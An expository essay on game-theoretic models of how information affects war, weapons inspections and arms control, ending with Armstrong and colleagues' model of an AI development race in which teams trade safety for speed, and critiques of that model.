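B makes the low offer and runs a 50 per cent risk of war. It would rather concede 0.7 than fight for certain, but it would rather still gamble on a cheap settlement. In general, B gambles when the probability it gives to a strong A is no more than

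(*s* − *w*) / (*s* − *w* + *a* + *b*)

where *s* is a strong A's chance of winning and *w* is a weak A's. With these numbers, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

If B knew how strong A was, there would be no war in this example, because B would offer a strong A 0.7 and a weak A 0.4, and each would accept. But a weak A doesn't always want B to know that it is weak. If B thinks A is 70 per cent likely to be strong, it avoids the risk of war by offering 0.7 to either type. A weak A then gets 0.3 more than it would if B knew it was weak.

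Uncertainty about a rival's willingness to fight can also lead to war. Fearon shows that B may agree with A about the odds of winning and still have private information about how much it minds the costs of war. The disagreement about relative strength that Blainey describes can therefore lead to war but is not necessary for it.

### Can rational countries fight out of mutual optimism?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war. Their theorem shows that no Bayesian Nash equilibrium includes such a war when everyone knows that war is wasteful, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, and both can see that it is about to start.

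A rival's readiness to fight is evidence about who would win. A country that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning should ask why its opponent is also willing to go to war. The opponent probably knows something that makes it confident, so the country should lower its own estimate. If both sides reason like this, at least one will prefer to settle.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on giving each country a move that guarantees peace whatever the other does. Such a move lets a country impose a settlement on a rival that strictly prefers war. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a country can avoid war only by offering terms that its rival will accept. War happens when B is optimistic enough to make a low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it, a combination they call mutual optimism.

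Their assumption fits most international crises better, since a government cannot stop an invasion just by choosing to negotiate. But their definition of optimism is weaker than Blainey's, in which leaders deceive themselves. The strong A in their model is "optimistic" only in the sense that it correctly knows its own strength, and B may have weighed the odds well. The two models agree more than the dispute suggests, because rational countries that are fully informed about their present strength do not fight in either one.

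### Countries that keep each other guessing

The models discussed so far take private information as given. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains where it can come from. In its model, countries secretly decide how much to arm and then bargain. Meirowitz and Sartori find that countries create uncertainty about their own strength even though doing so risks war.

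In a simple example, two countries dispute a stake worth 1. Arming costs 0.05, an armed country beats an unarmed one nine times in ten, and war costs each side 0.1. If both countries were sure to arm, they would split the stake equally and each end up with 0.45. But either could secretly not arm, still get half and end up with 0.5. If neither were expected to arm, either could secretly do so, attack and expect 0.75. Neither pattern can last, so each country has to make its arming unpredictable. A country that makes a tough demand may then find that its rival is better armed than it hoped.

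In this example, if each country could see the other's weapons before they bargained, this risk of war would disappear. But both countries would then be certain to pay for weapons, because an unarmed country facing a visibly armed one would have to give up most of the stake.

### When the truth about the future causes war

All these examples concern the chances of winning a war fought now. Countries also care how those chances will change, and accurate news about that can cause a war that would not have happened without it.

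Fearon models preventive war, in which a declining country attacks before its rival grows stronger, by making a few changes to the bargaining model. The stake now yields 1 every year, and each country values a year's yield at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so the yields from this year onwards are worth 10 in total. The winner of a war keeps the stake for good, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. Each year A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and 0.6 from next year onwards.

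If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. If it waits, its chance of winning a war will be so low that A can give it only 0.3 a year. Even if A gives B the whole stake this year to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, so B attacks. But if B wrongly believed that A's chance of winning would stay at 0.3, it would accept 0.6 this year, expecting to receive the same every year.

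| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B doesn't know that A will grow stronger | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| B knows, and attacks | 2 | 6 |
| A can bind itself to take only 0.3 a year | 3 | 7 |

The information is worth 2.7 to B, so B is right to want it. But the war wastes 2, and both countries would do better if A could commit to taking only a modest share. A cannot, because next year it will have both the strength and a reason to demand more. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

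If *δ* is the value of next year's yield relative to this year's, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances now and later, B attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *δ*)²

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.01. If A's chance instead rose from 0.3 to 0.6 over ten years, at three points a year, the condition would never hold, and A could keep the peace by taking less than its strength allowed while it grew, which a sudden leap leaves no time to do.

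Both countries in this model judge each other's aims and strength correctly, and Fearon observes that their agreement about relative power is part of what causes the war. He also points out that B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not expect A to attack it later.

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where a more aggressive Russian policy would threaten Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He doubts that German fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. But the fear made them much more willing to risk war.

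A similar problem arises when attacking first improves a country's chances. If A wins with probability 0.65 when it strikes first but only 0.4 when B does, and each side's losses from war equal 0.1 of the value of what they dispute, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.55 of that value, and B only if A gets no more than 0.5. No division satisfies both, even if each knows the other's strength and motives perfectly. Fearon thinks that advantages this large are rare and that smaller ones mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of possible deals.

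Accurate information about a rival's current strength and about how that strength is changing can therefore have opposite effects on the risk of war, even when a country learns both at once. Counting the rival's missiles helps the two countries agree on their odds in a war today, but visiting the missile factory may also show that those odds won't last.

### Weapons programmes that a rival can watch

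Power can also shift because a country chooses to build a new weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that when rivals can see such a programme clearly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the country from starting it. When they can't, war becomes possible, because a country may risk building in secret and a suspicious rival may attack a country that is building nothing. They explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a mistaken attack of this kind. In their model, early and reliable information prevents war because it arrives while the country can still change its mind.

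Information gathered while a weapons programme is under way is less reassuring. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that has no deal with its rival, watches the rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Because the state sees the programme imperfectly, it may attack by mistake or be surprised by a finished weapon. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage countries to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a state confident of seeing danger in time can let a rival's programme run for longer.

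Better monitoring can also mean fewer weapons. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that know each other's aims but still build up arms over time. If an attacker needs one and a half times as many weapons as the defender, both states stop at three units each, because a state that secretly added one more would have only four against three. If each could add two units before the other noticed, both would need five to be equally safe.

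*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. In Fearon's terms, this argument holds only if the technology would shift power greatly and quickly, and the rival expects it to.

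### What the evidence supports

Researchers cannot easily test these theories, because they rarely know what leaders privately believed. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) uses equality of power as a proxy for uncertainty, assuming that the winner is hardest to predict when rivals are about equally strong. It finds that militarised conflict is more likely between such rivals. Equality by itself does not change the width of the bargaining range, so the finding is consistent with uncertainty causing the conflict. But near-equal rivals may also fight because one is overtaking the other, and both may understand that shift accurately.

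Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that anyone could use such theories to predict particular wars. If outsiders can see a cause of war in advance, the rivals can usually see it too and adjust their bargaining. The remaining causes are those the rivals could not see, so explaining why one crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Fearon found another reason for caution in the diplomatic record. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should have concluded that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which they did so, although they often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that failures to cope with complexity may cause more disagreement about military odds than secrets do. If so, better analysis of facts that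 both sides already have could prevent some wars.

The evidence on shifting power is also mixed. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the interaction between a country seeking the bomb and a state that might attack it. But Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, argues that real shifts in power and large first-strike advantages rarely create such dangers today, and that policymakers often imagine them. If he is right, accurate news about a rival's future strength will avert more preventive wars than it causes.

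## When secrecy about weapons keeps the peace, and when inspection does

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires members without nuclear weapons to let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities. The usual argument for inspections is that secrecy makes other states afraid, so proof that a state is unarmed makes an attack on it less likely. But a weak state may have enemies who would attack if they knew it was unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, argue that leaving such enemies unsure whether the state is armed, a policy known as *strategic ambiguity*, can deter them and reduce the state's need for weapons.

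### Why a small state might keep quiet

Baliga and Sjöström later gave a simpler version of the model in *The Hobbesian Trap*. A small state invests in a weapons programme, and a large state sees how much. A larger investment makes success more likely, but only the small state learns whether the programme has succeeded. The small state can then display its weapons, let inspectors confirm that it has none, or keep quiet. It cannot fake either kind of proof, whereas in the conflict game a hawk could call itself a dove. Finally, the large state decides whether to attack.

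The large state is either fearful or greedy. A fearful state wants peace but attacks if it thinks the small state is probably armed, for instance because it fears the weapons might reach terrorists. A greedy state wants something the small state has, such as natural resources, and attacks if it thinks the small state is probably unarmed.

If the small state knows whether the large state is driven by fear or greed, keeping quiet won't conceal whether it is armed. When the large state is fearful, an unarmed small state will invite inspectors in, so refusing inspection reveals that a state is armed. When the large state is greedy, an armed small state will display its weapons, so keeping quiet reveals that a state has none.

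Real ambiguity is possible only if the small state doesn't know which motive it faces, or if it has several rivals with different motives. Suppose a greedy state attacks if it thinks the chance that the small state is armed is below 30 per cent, and a fearful one attacks if it thinks the chance is 60 per cent or more. The small state thinks the two motives are equally likely. It invests just enough to have a 30 per cent chance of being armed, then keeps quiet.

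| What the large state knows | If greedy | If fearful | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of weapons is 0.3 | Holds back | Holds back | 0% |
| The small state is armed | Holds back | Attacks | 50% |
| The small state is unarmed | Attacks | Holds back | 50% |

The small state has no reason to reveal whether it has weapons, since proof either way would provoke one of the two types. But if compulsory inspections or a new surveillance technology revealed the truth, the chance of an attack would rise from zero to one half.

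Forced disclosure can also lead to more weapons. Suppose the large state is 80 per cent likely to be greedy. With disclosure, a small state that has a 30 per cent chance of being armed faces a 62 per cent chance of attack. Expanding its programme until it is 90 per cent likely to be armed cuts the chance of attack to 26 per cent. A state that could keep quiet would be safe with the smaller programme.

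These results depend on which threshold is higher. Suppose a greedy state attacks when the chance of meeting weapons is below 0.6, and a fearful state attacks when it is 0.3 or above. Then no programme deters both. At 0.2 the greedy state attacks, at 0.8 the fearful one does, and at 0.4 both do. Ambiguity prevents every attack only if a modest chance of meeting weapons is high enough to deter a greedy state and low enough for a fearful state to tolerate.

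### Fewer weapons can mean more attacks

In the original 2008 model, the large state cannot see how much the small state invests. The large state may be a dove, which does not want to attack, a hawk, which wants to attack regardless, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small state is unarmed. The small state may also, with low probability, be what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists. An ordinary small state may hide its weapons because displaying them could make it look crazy.

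Whether the large state benefits from ambiguity depends on how much weapons cost. If weapons are expensive enough, ordinary small states will not try to build them even under inspection, so ambiguity has no advantage. If weapons are very cheap, small states will try to build them even under ambiguity, and opportunists would rather know whether those states have succeeded. At intermediate costs, ambiguity can discourage so much arming that every type of large state prefers it.

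But ambiguity can make attacks more likely even when it leaves fewer small states armed. Suppose half of all weapons programmes succeed, one small state in ten is crazy, and large states are 50 per cent doves, 20 per cent opportunists and 30 per cent hawks. With compulsory inspection, every small state tries to arm and half succeed. Hawks attack regardless and opportunists attack the unarmed half, so the chance of an attack is 40 per cent. For one set of costs that fits the model's assumptions, ambiguity reduces the chance that the small state is armed from 50 to 19 per cent, but raises the chance of an attack to about 48 per cent. Most opportunists take the risk because so few small states are armed. All types of large state still prefer ambiguity, because they are less likely to face dangerous weapons.

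In this model, the small state also has reason to be suspicious of demands for inspection. Hawks and doves have already decided what to do, so they mainly want the small state not to arm. Opportunists want to know whether it is safe to attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which some opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves send conciliatory messages. A small state that receives a demand can infer that the large state will attack if inspectors find no weapons. This equilibrium requires hawks to be rare enough, relative to doves, that the conciliatory message is reassuring.

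### Iraq before 2003

Saddam Hussein did not reveal the truth about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons) in the early 1990s, when it had them, or in the late 1990s, when it did not. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of his regime reporting that Saddam told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. They interpret this as "deterrence by doubt".

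The policy ended in the American invasion of 2003, whose stated purpose was to disarm Iraq. In the example with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, keeping quiet also leads to an attack if a fearful state thinks the chance of weapons is above 0.6, or if it becomes so worried about terrorism that its threshold drops below 0.3. If it attacks whenever the chance is 0.7, it will find no weapons three times in ten.

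The simple model leaves out the further danger that the large state misjudges the odds, because it assumes that the state knows the size of the weapons programme. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden its programmes well in the past, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies. In the mistaken attacks that the 2008 model does include, an opportunist gambles that a small state is unarmed and finds that it has weapons, which is the reverse of what happened in Iraq.

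Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, describe a situation closer to Iraq's. In their model, the large state wants to attack only if the small state has a bomb or will soon have one, and some small states would rather be attacked than open their facilities. They find that the large state may attack an unarmed state that refuses inspection, even when the large state's spies correctly report no bomb.

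Suppose the large state is 80 per cent sure that the small state has a bomb, and its spies are right 70 per cent of the time. A correct report of "no bomb" lowers its estimate only to 63 per cent, which may still be high enough for it to attack. If the spies were right 90 per cent of the time, the same report would lower it to 31 per cent. Jelnov and colleagues find that more accurate intelligence makes the large state less eager to attack, and that unreliable intelligence never makes the small state less likely to build a bomb. Their conclusion differs from Baliga and Sjöström's because the large state in their model does not want to attack a defenceless neighbour.

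Coe and Vaynman reject the idea that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, citing Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and ample evidence against it. In their view, Saddam resisted inspections because they endangered his life. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The agency responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

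This account, unlike bluffing alone, explains why almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would threaten the regime's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

The two explanations could both be true, but they have different implications for inspection. If Saddam feared revealing that he had no weapons, any competent inspection would have exposed what he wanted to hide. If he feared revealing how his guards protected him, he might have accepted inspectors he trusted to keep that secret.

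### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman think the same difficulty explains why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Building weapons is expensive, so both sides could gain from an agreement to build fewer. They could prevent cheating if each gave the other enough access. But the access a state needs to check that its rival is complying may also show it how to attack that rival.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

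(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from being armed compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

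If *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 1, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.1, monitoring has to detect at least one attempt in three. If a faster technology doubles *λ* to 0.2, monitoring has to detect at least seven in eight.

A deal must also be safe for the state that opens up. Suppose any monitoring that detects more than half of all attempts to cheat would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two states can then make a deal in the first case but not in the second. If openness carried no military risk, they could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could allow near-perfect monitoring.

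Coe and Vaynman compare this prediction with several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without agreeing to inspections. A battleship took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious violation. The same governments failed to limit land and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and outsiders could not easily tell which civilian aircraft factories would make bombers.

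Inspectors could have checked those forces, as they had already done in defeated Germany. But Britain feared what they would find. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British officials also worried that France, if it found out, would stop believing in Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. Secrecy about this weakness supported British deterrence and helped France feel safer than it was.

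Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union later reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could monitor missiles in fixed silos without inspectors. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to watch. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but its officials eventually realised that they could not accept them at their own secret sites.

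The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 with more limited inspections. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The monitoring was good enough for both sides to agree to the treaty, although the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations.

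These cases fit the theory well, but they do not show that the risk of exposure was always the main obstacle. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that the military had resisted them mostly to hide its excess and incompetence. They may have judged the risk to be smaller because they already wanted a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be willing to agree in principle before anyone can work out how to enforce an agreement. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, finds that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after domestic political changes, although battleships were no harder to count than before.

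Detecting a violation also does little good if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront other countries over violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In the numerical example above, if the monitoring state punished only half of the attempts it detected early, it would have to detect two in three instead of one in three.

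### Inspections and open skies

Some treaties have made openness itself the goal. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* says that this treaty, the INF Treaty, New START and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty stabilised the competition between East and West and made it more predictable.

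It is difficult to tell how much of that stability came from the treaties, because peaceful relations may have produced much of the transparency as well as resulting from it. Governments tend to share more information when relations improve and less when they deteriorate. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and Open Skies in 2020 (HCSS, 2024), and Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

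Inspections can also work well without producing clear evidence. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues that an inspector with better equipment has more reason to trust a suspicious sign, but also more reason to think that the other side would not dare to cheat. Suppose one state in five cheats under a weak system, which raises the alarm for 60 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest states. An alarm then means a 60 per cent chance of cheating. A better system might raise the alarm for 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest states, and deter all but one state in fifty from cheating. An alarm would then mean only a 27 per cent chance of cheating. A government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong in a larger share of its accusations under the better system, despite having better information.

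### Satellites and serious disputes

Spy satellites come closest to the forced disclosure in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because they don't need the consent of the country they observe. A 1950 RAND report, discussed in Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, predicted that Soviet leaders would see this loss of secrecy as a lasting threat to their security. But according to Early and Gartzke's *Spying from Space* (2021), satellites seem to have made serious conflict less likely.

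Early and Gartzke studied militarised disputes with many casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Pairs in which either the potential aggressor or its target had reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to have such a dispute, and the effect was especially strong when both had them. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that states with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack even when the analysis accounted for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

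Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a government that knows a satellite is overhead still can't hide an army from it. A potential attacker therefore knows its victim will probably see it coming, and a state that expects a warning has less need to strike first.

Satellites also help attackers by showing them where to strike. Early and Gartzke argue that this advantage usually leads to concessions instead of war because both sides know about it. Their argument fits Fearon's bargaining model, but it also means that fewer disputes may partly reflect weaker countries giving way.

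The statistical evidence has a selection problem because governments chose whether to acquire satellites. Those that did were often rich and powerful, and the most prominent pair of rivals with satellites, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had nuclear weapons. Controlling for military power and alliances accounts for some of these differences, but such countries may still have avoided major clashes for reasons other than satellites.

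The records of disputes also have a problem. Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, show that the standard data combine military action between states with action against private citizens, which counts as a dispute only if their government protests. They argue that this mixture biases most studies of conflict, and that looking only at fatal disputes does not fix it. The satellite study is evidence of a link between surveillance and fewer serious disputes, but weaker evidence that giving a particular country a satellite would make it safer.

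Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a hard test for the theory. While Russian troops were gathering at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote on Good Authority that satellites had made it impossible to hide the build-up, and that Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. Putin invaded anyway, and once the war had begun, Gartzke and Early pointed out that Ukrainian soldiers could use satellite images to see where Russia was preparing to strike. The images helped Ukraine defend itself, but before the invasion they could not show whether Putin meant to attack.

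## How knowing the gap can make a technology race more reckless

Surveillance can help prevent surprise attacks, but in a technology race the danger may come from the technology itself, and knowing more about a rival can increase that danger. Armstrong and colleagues showed this with a simple model in a 2013 technical report, a version of which appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. Although they had AI in mind, the model applies to any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

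### Capability, safety and enmity

In the simplest version, two teams compete, each with a capability that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology without safety precautions, given its talent, money and other resources.

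Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. Once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level. Its technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 4, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by four times as much as any team could gain by dropping its precautions. If *µ* is 0.5, even the weakest team could overtake the strongest by taking enough risk.

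A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. A team that would lose ten times as much from a disaster as from a rival's success has an enmity of 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium. Teams might reach one gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

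### What each team does with what it knows

Suppose neither team knows anything about its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Both teams then choose the same safety *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the cut brings a gain of *εes*/*µ*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/2. The gain and the cost balance when

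*s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

If this comes to more than 1, both teams take complete precautions.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. In equilibrium it chooses

*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*)

again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are safer because they are likely to win without taking risks. With this rule, a team's score is *ex*/(1 + *e*), so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. A cut of *ε* therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is up to *ε*(1 + *e*)/*e* higher, which is worth *ε*(1 + *e*)*s*/*µ* on average. The cost is *ε* times the team's existing chance of winning, *x*/*µ*. The two are equal when *s* is *x*/(1 + *e*).

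If both capabilities are public, the more capable team always wins in equilibrium, but it must keep its safety low enough that the laggard has no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The laggard can win by choosing just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the laggard would cut its safety and overtake.

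If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is already worth 0.2. It has nothing to gain by overtaking. In general, a laggard that is behind by a gap Δ can win with a safety of *s* − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays whenever *es* is more than Δ, so the highest safety the leader can keep is

*s* = Δ/*e*

A leader whose gap is larger than *e* can take complete precautions, while one barely ahead of a bitter rival can take almost none. Because *e* measures the laggard's enmity, a leader that overestimates it skips precautions it could have taken without losing the race.

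### How the risks compare

To find the overall risk of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the two teams might have.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or 0 if this is negative |
| Own capability | 1 − 2*µ*/(3(1 + *e*)) if *µ* is below 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²) |
| Both capabilities | 1 − *µ*/(3*e*) if *µ* is below *e*, otherwise *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²) |

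The formulas for small *µ* follow from two averages. The more capable of two random teams has an average capability of 2*µ*/3, and the average gap between the two teams' capabilities is *µ*/3. Dividing the first by 1 + *e* and the second by *e* gives the two formulas for the winner's average safety.

Some examples show how the order can change:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
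|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A risk of 0 means that competition gives neither team a reason to skimp, since the model treats complete precautions as completely effective.

In the top three rows, the more the teams know, the more likely a disaster is. Armstrong and colleagues call this an *information hazard*, meaning true information whose spread can do harm. They take the term from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which challenges the common assumption that spreading knowledge is good.

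Armstrong and colleagues state the finding too broadly in their report's abstract, as a rule that the danger increases the more teams know. In the bottom two rows, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, an exception they acknowledge later in the report. Full knowledge is safer for any *µ* below about 1.7 when enmity is 0.5, and for any *µ* below about 4.1 when enmity is 0.1.

This matters for AI because many people who worry about an AI disaster think it would be far worse than losing the race. Teams that shared this view would have low enmity on the model's scale, even if they disliked each other. In the model, openness is better than private knowledge for such teams under a much wider range of conditions than the abstract suggests.

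### Weak winners and close races

With private knowledge, only weak teams take risks, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak. Public knowledge leads the winner to take risks when the teams are closely matched, however strong they are.

Suppose enmity is 1 and *µ* is 4. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2, and both teams are below 2 a quarter of the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens 44 per cent of the time. Doubling *µ* to 8 reduces the chance that both teams are below 2 to 6 per cent, but reduces the chance that the gap is less than 1 only to 23 per cent. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

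Lower enmity improves safety more when capabilities are public. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a given small lead can double its safety, while a team that knows only its own capability raises its safety by just a third. That team still has some incentive to cut safety because its possible rivals also become more careful. Their scores then bunch together, so the team can overtake more of them with a small cut in safety.

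Adding teams can reduce the risk under private knowledge while increasing it under public knowledge. When enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 6, moving from two teams to five reduces the risk under private knowledge from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Under public knowledge, the same change raises the risk from 8 to 19 per cent, because the best two of five teams are likely to be close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in special cases and only if the new teams did not know each other's capabilities.

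### Why teams would look anyway

Mutual ignorance would be hard to preserve, even though both teams benefit from it. For example, when enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2, teams that know nothing both take complete precautions, and each has an average payoff of 0.5.

Suppose one team secretly learns both teams' capabilities while its rival remains ignorant and fully cautious. The informed team changes nothing if it is ahead, but if it is behind by less than 1, it cuts its safety just enough to win. Its average payoff rises to 0.71, its rival's falls to about 0.13, and the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 17 per cent. If both capabilities become public, each team's payoff is 0.29 and the risk is 42 per cent.

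Each team therefore has a good reason to find out how large the gap is, even though it would prefer that neither team knew. The harm comes from how both teams respond to that knowledge, and refusing to look would not protect a team from a rival that looked.

### The jump at the winning line

The most important objection is to the rule that the higher score wins by any margin. If two teams have equal scores, one can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty with a tiny cut in safety, which adds very little risk of disaster. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 LessWrong post written partly with Nuño Sempere, compares this jump in reward to a cliff. A team therefore always gains by cutting safety a little more than its rival.

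The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that rises smoothly with effort. A team should then move resources from safety to speed only if

(proportional fall in its chance of a safe result) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (proportional loss it expects if the rival wins)

Suppose a shortcut would raise a team's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent and lower its chance of a safe result from 80 to 76 per cent. Proportionally, the chance of winning rises by a tenth and the chance of a safe result falls by a twentieth, so the left side is one half. If the rival is equally safe, the right side equals the enmity, so the shortcut is worth taking at an enmity of 0.8 but not at 0.3. With the cliff, a team tied with its rival would take a small enough shortcut at either level of enmity.

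In this version, a team also has less reason to cut corners if its rival is likely to build the technology safely, because losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a reckless one. Accurate news that a competitor takes safety seriously could therefore make both sides more careful, which news about capabilities alone would not do.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is a special case of the post's more general model, with the cliff restored. The cliff is sharp when teams have full information. Uncertainty about a rival's capability blurs it, because a team no longer knows how small a cut in safety would be enough to win. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying beneath the post, found this explanation of the information hazard more satisfying than the original. He argued that such cliffs mostly don't exist, since nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second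 can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that it probably isn't a problem for teams to know a little more about each other.

Shah's conclusion is plausible if he is right about real races. Emery-Xu and colleagues also call certain victory for the best performer a "strong assumption", and they add luck to the contest to test it. But the cliff cannot explain all of the original results. When enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, public knowledge is still safer than private knowledge, even though public knowledge exposes the cliff completely and private knowledge blurs it.

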